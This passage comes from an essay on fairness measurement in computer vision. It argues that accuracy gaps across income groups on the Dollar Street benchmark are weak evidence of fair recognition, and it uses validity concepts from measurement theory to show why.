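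In photo search, a wrong result usually means a moment's extra scrolling. Missing a photograph may be worse, because the user might never learn that it exists. How to measure fairness also depends on which collection people are searching. When a family searches its own album, its photographs are ranked only against one another, so a ranking of all Dollar Street homes together is weak evidence of how well the search will work for them. In a public archive, photographs from rich and poor homes are ranked together. If the first hundred results for "toilet" all come from rich homes, a teacher who wants to show how people live will give the class a false picture. Serving rich and poor users equally well would not fix this, because the teacher may be rich and the families in the missing photographs poor.

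Even within one technology, the harm an error does depends on how the technology is used. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest when police use face recognition to find wanted people, and that a missed match can contribute to a deportation when a government uses it to check that migrants comply with their visas.

### Why a benchmark average can't settle it

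Social scientists say an instrument has construct validity when it measures what it is meant to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a process of starting with a broad concept, defining it precisely, and only then designing an instrument and taking measurements. For the aid for blind users, the broad concept is fair recognition. A precise definition might be that blind people at every income can identify the medicines in their homes, with no more than one wrong name in a hundred. An instrument would then need photographs by blind people, a way to record "I'm not sure", and enough homes at each income. Researchers who report a Dollar Street gap as a fairness result skip the precise definition and use an instrument built for another purpose.

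*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes several kinds of evidence that could support such a result. One is content validity, which means that the test covers the whole concept. Dollar Street covers objects and incomes, but not users, the consequences of errors or what people could reasonably expect. Its income figure is only a stand-in for social position, which Jacobs and Wallach say also includes wealth, education and occupation.

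A score has predictive validity if it forecasts something that matters outside the test. Nobody appears to have checked whether models with smaller gaps on Dollar Street make fewer harmful errors for poor users. A score has discriminant validity if it is independent of things it isn't supposed to measure. A Dollar Street average has poor discriminant validity because wrong or overlapping labels can change the gap without any change in how the model treats people.

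*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which follows Jacobs and Wallach, also considers the consequences of using a measurement. Goyal and colleagues, who designed the home-by-home Dollar Street test as a fairness indicator, warned that people might confuse a benchmark with "an operational definition of fairness". They expected their indicators to become unreliable if developers optimised for them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) also warns that benchmarks of contested ideas such as fairness create a false sense of certainty.

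General-purpose models make the problem harder because they have no single use. *Bridging the Digital Divide* argues that a model's standard of diversity should match its intended users, and that a model meant as a foundation for many applications should meet the highest standard. This is a reasonable precaution, but someone still has to test each application. OpenAI released CLIP with documentation that put every deployed use out of scope, but developers still used it as a filter.

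Mittelstadt and colleagues accept differences between groups as a warning that a system may be harming some people, and object mainly to using them to decide which model to deploy. A wide gap on Dollar Street is a good reason to test an aid for blind users in poor homes before releasing it. The developer would then have to measure how often the aid misnames a medicine there and how often it signals uncertainty, and find out whether residents can get the same help another way.
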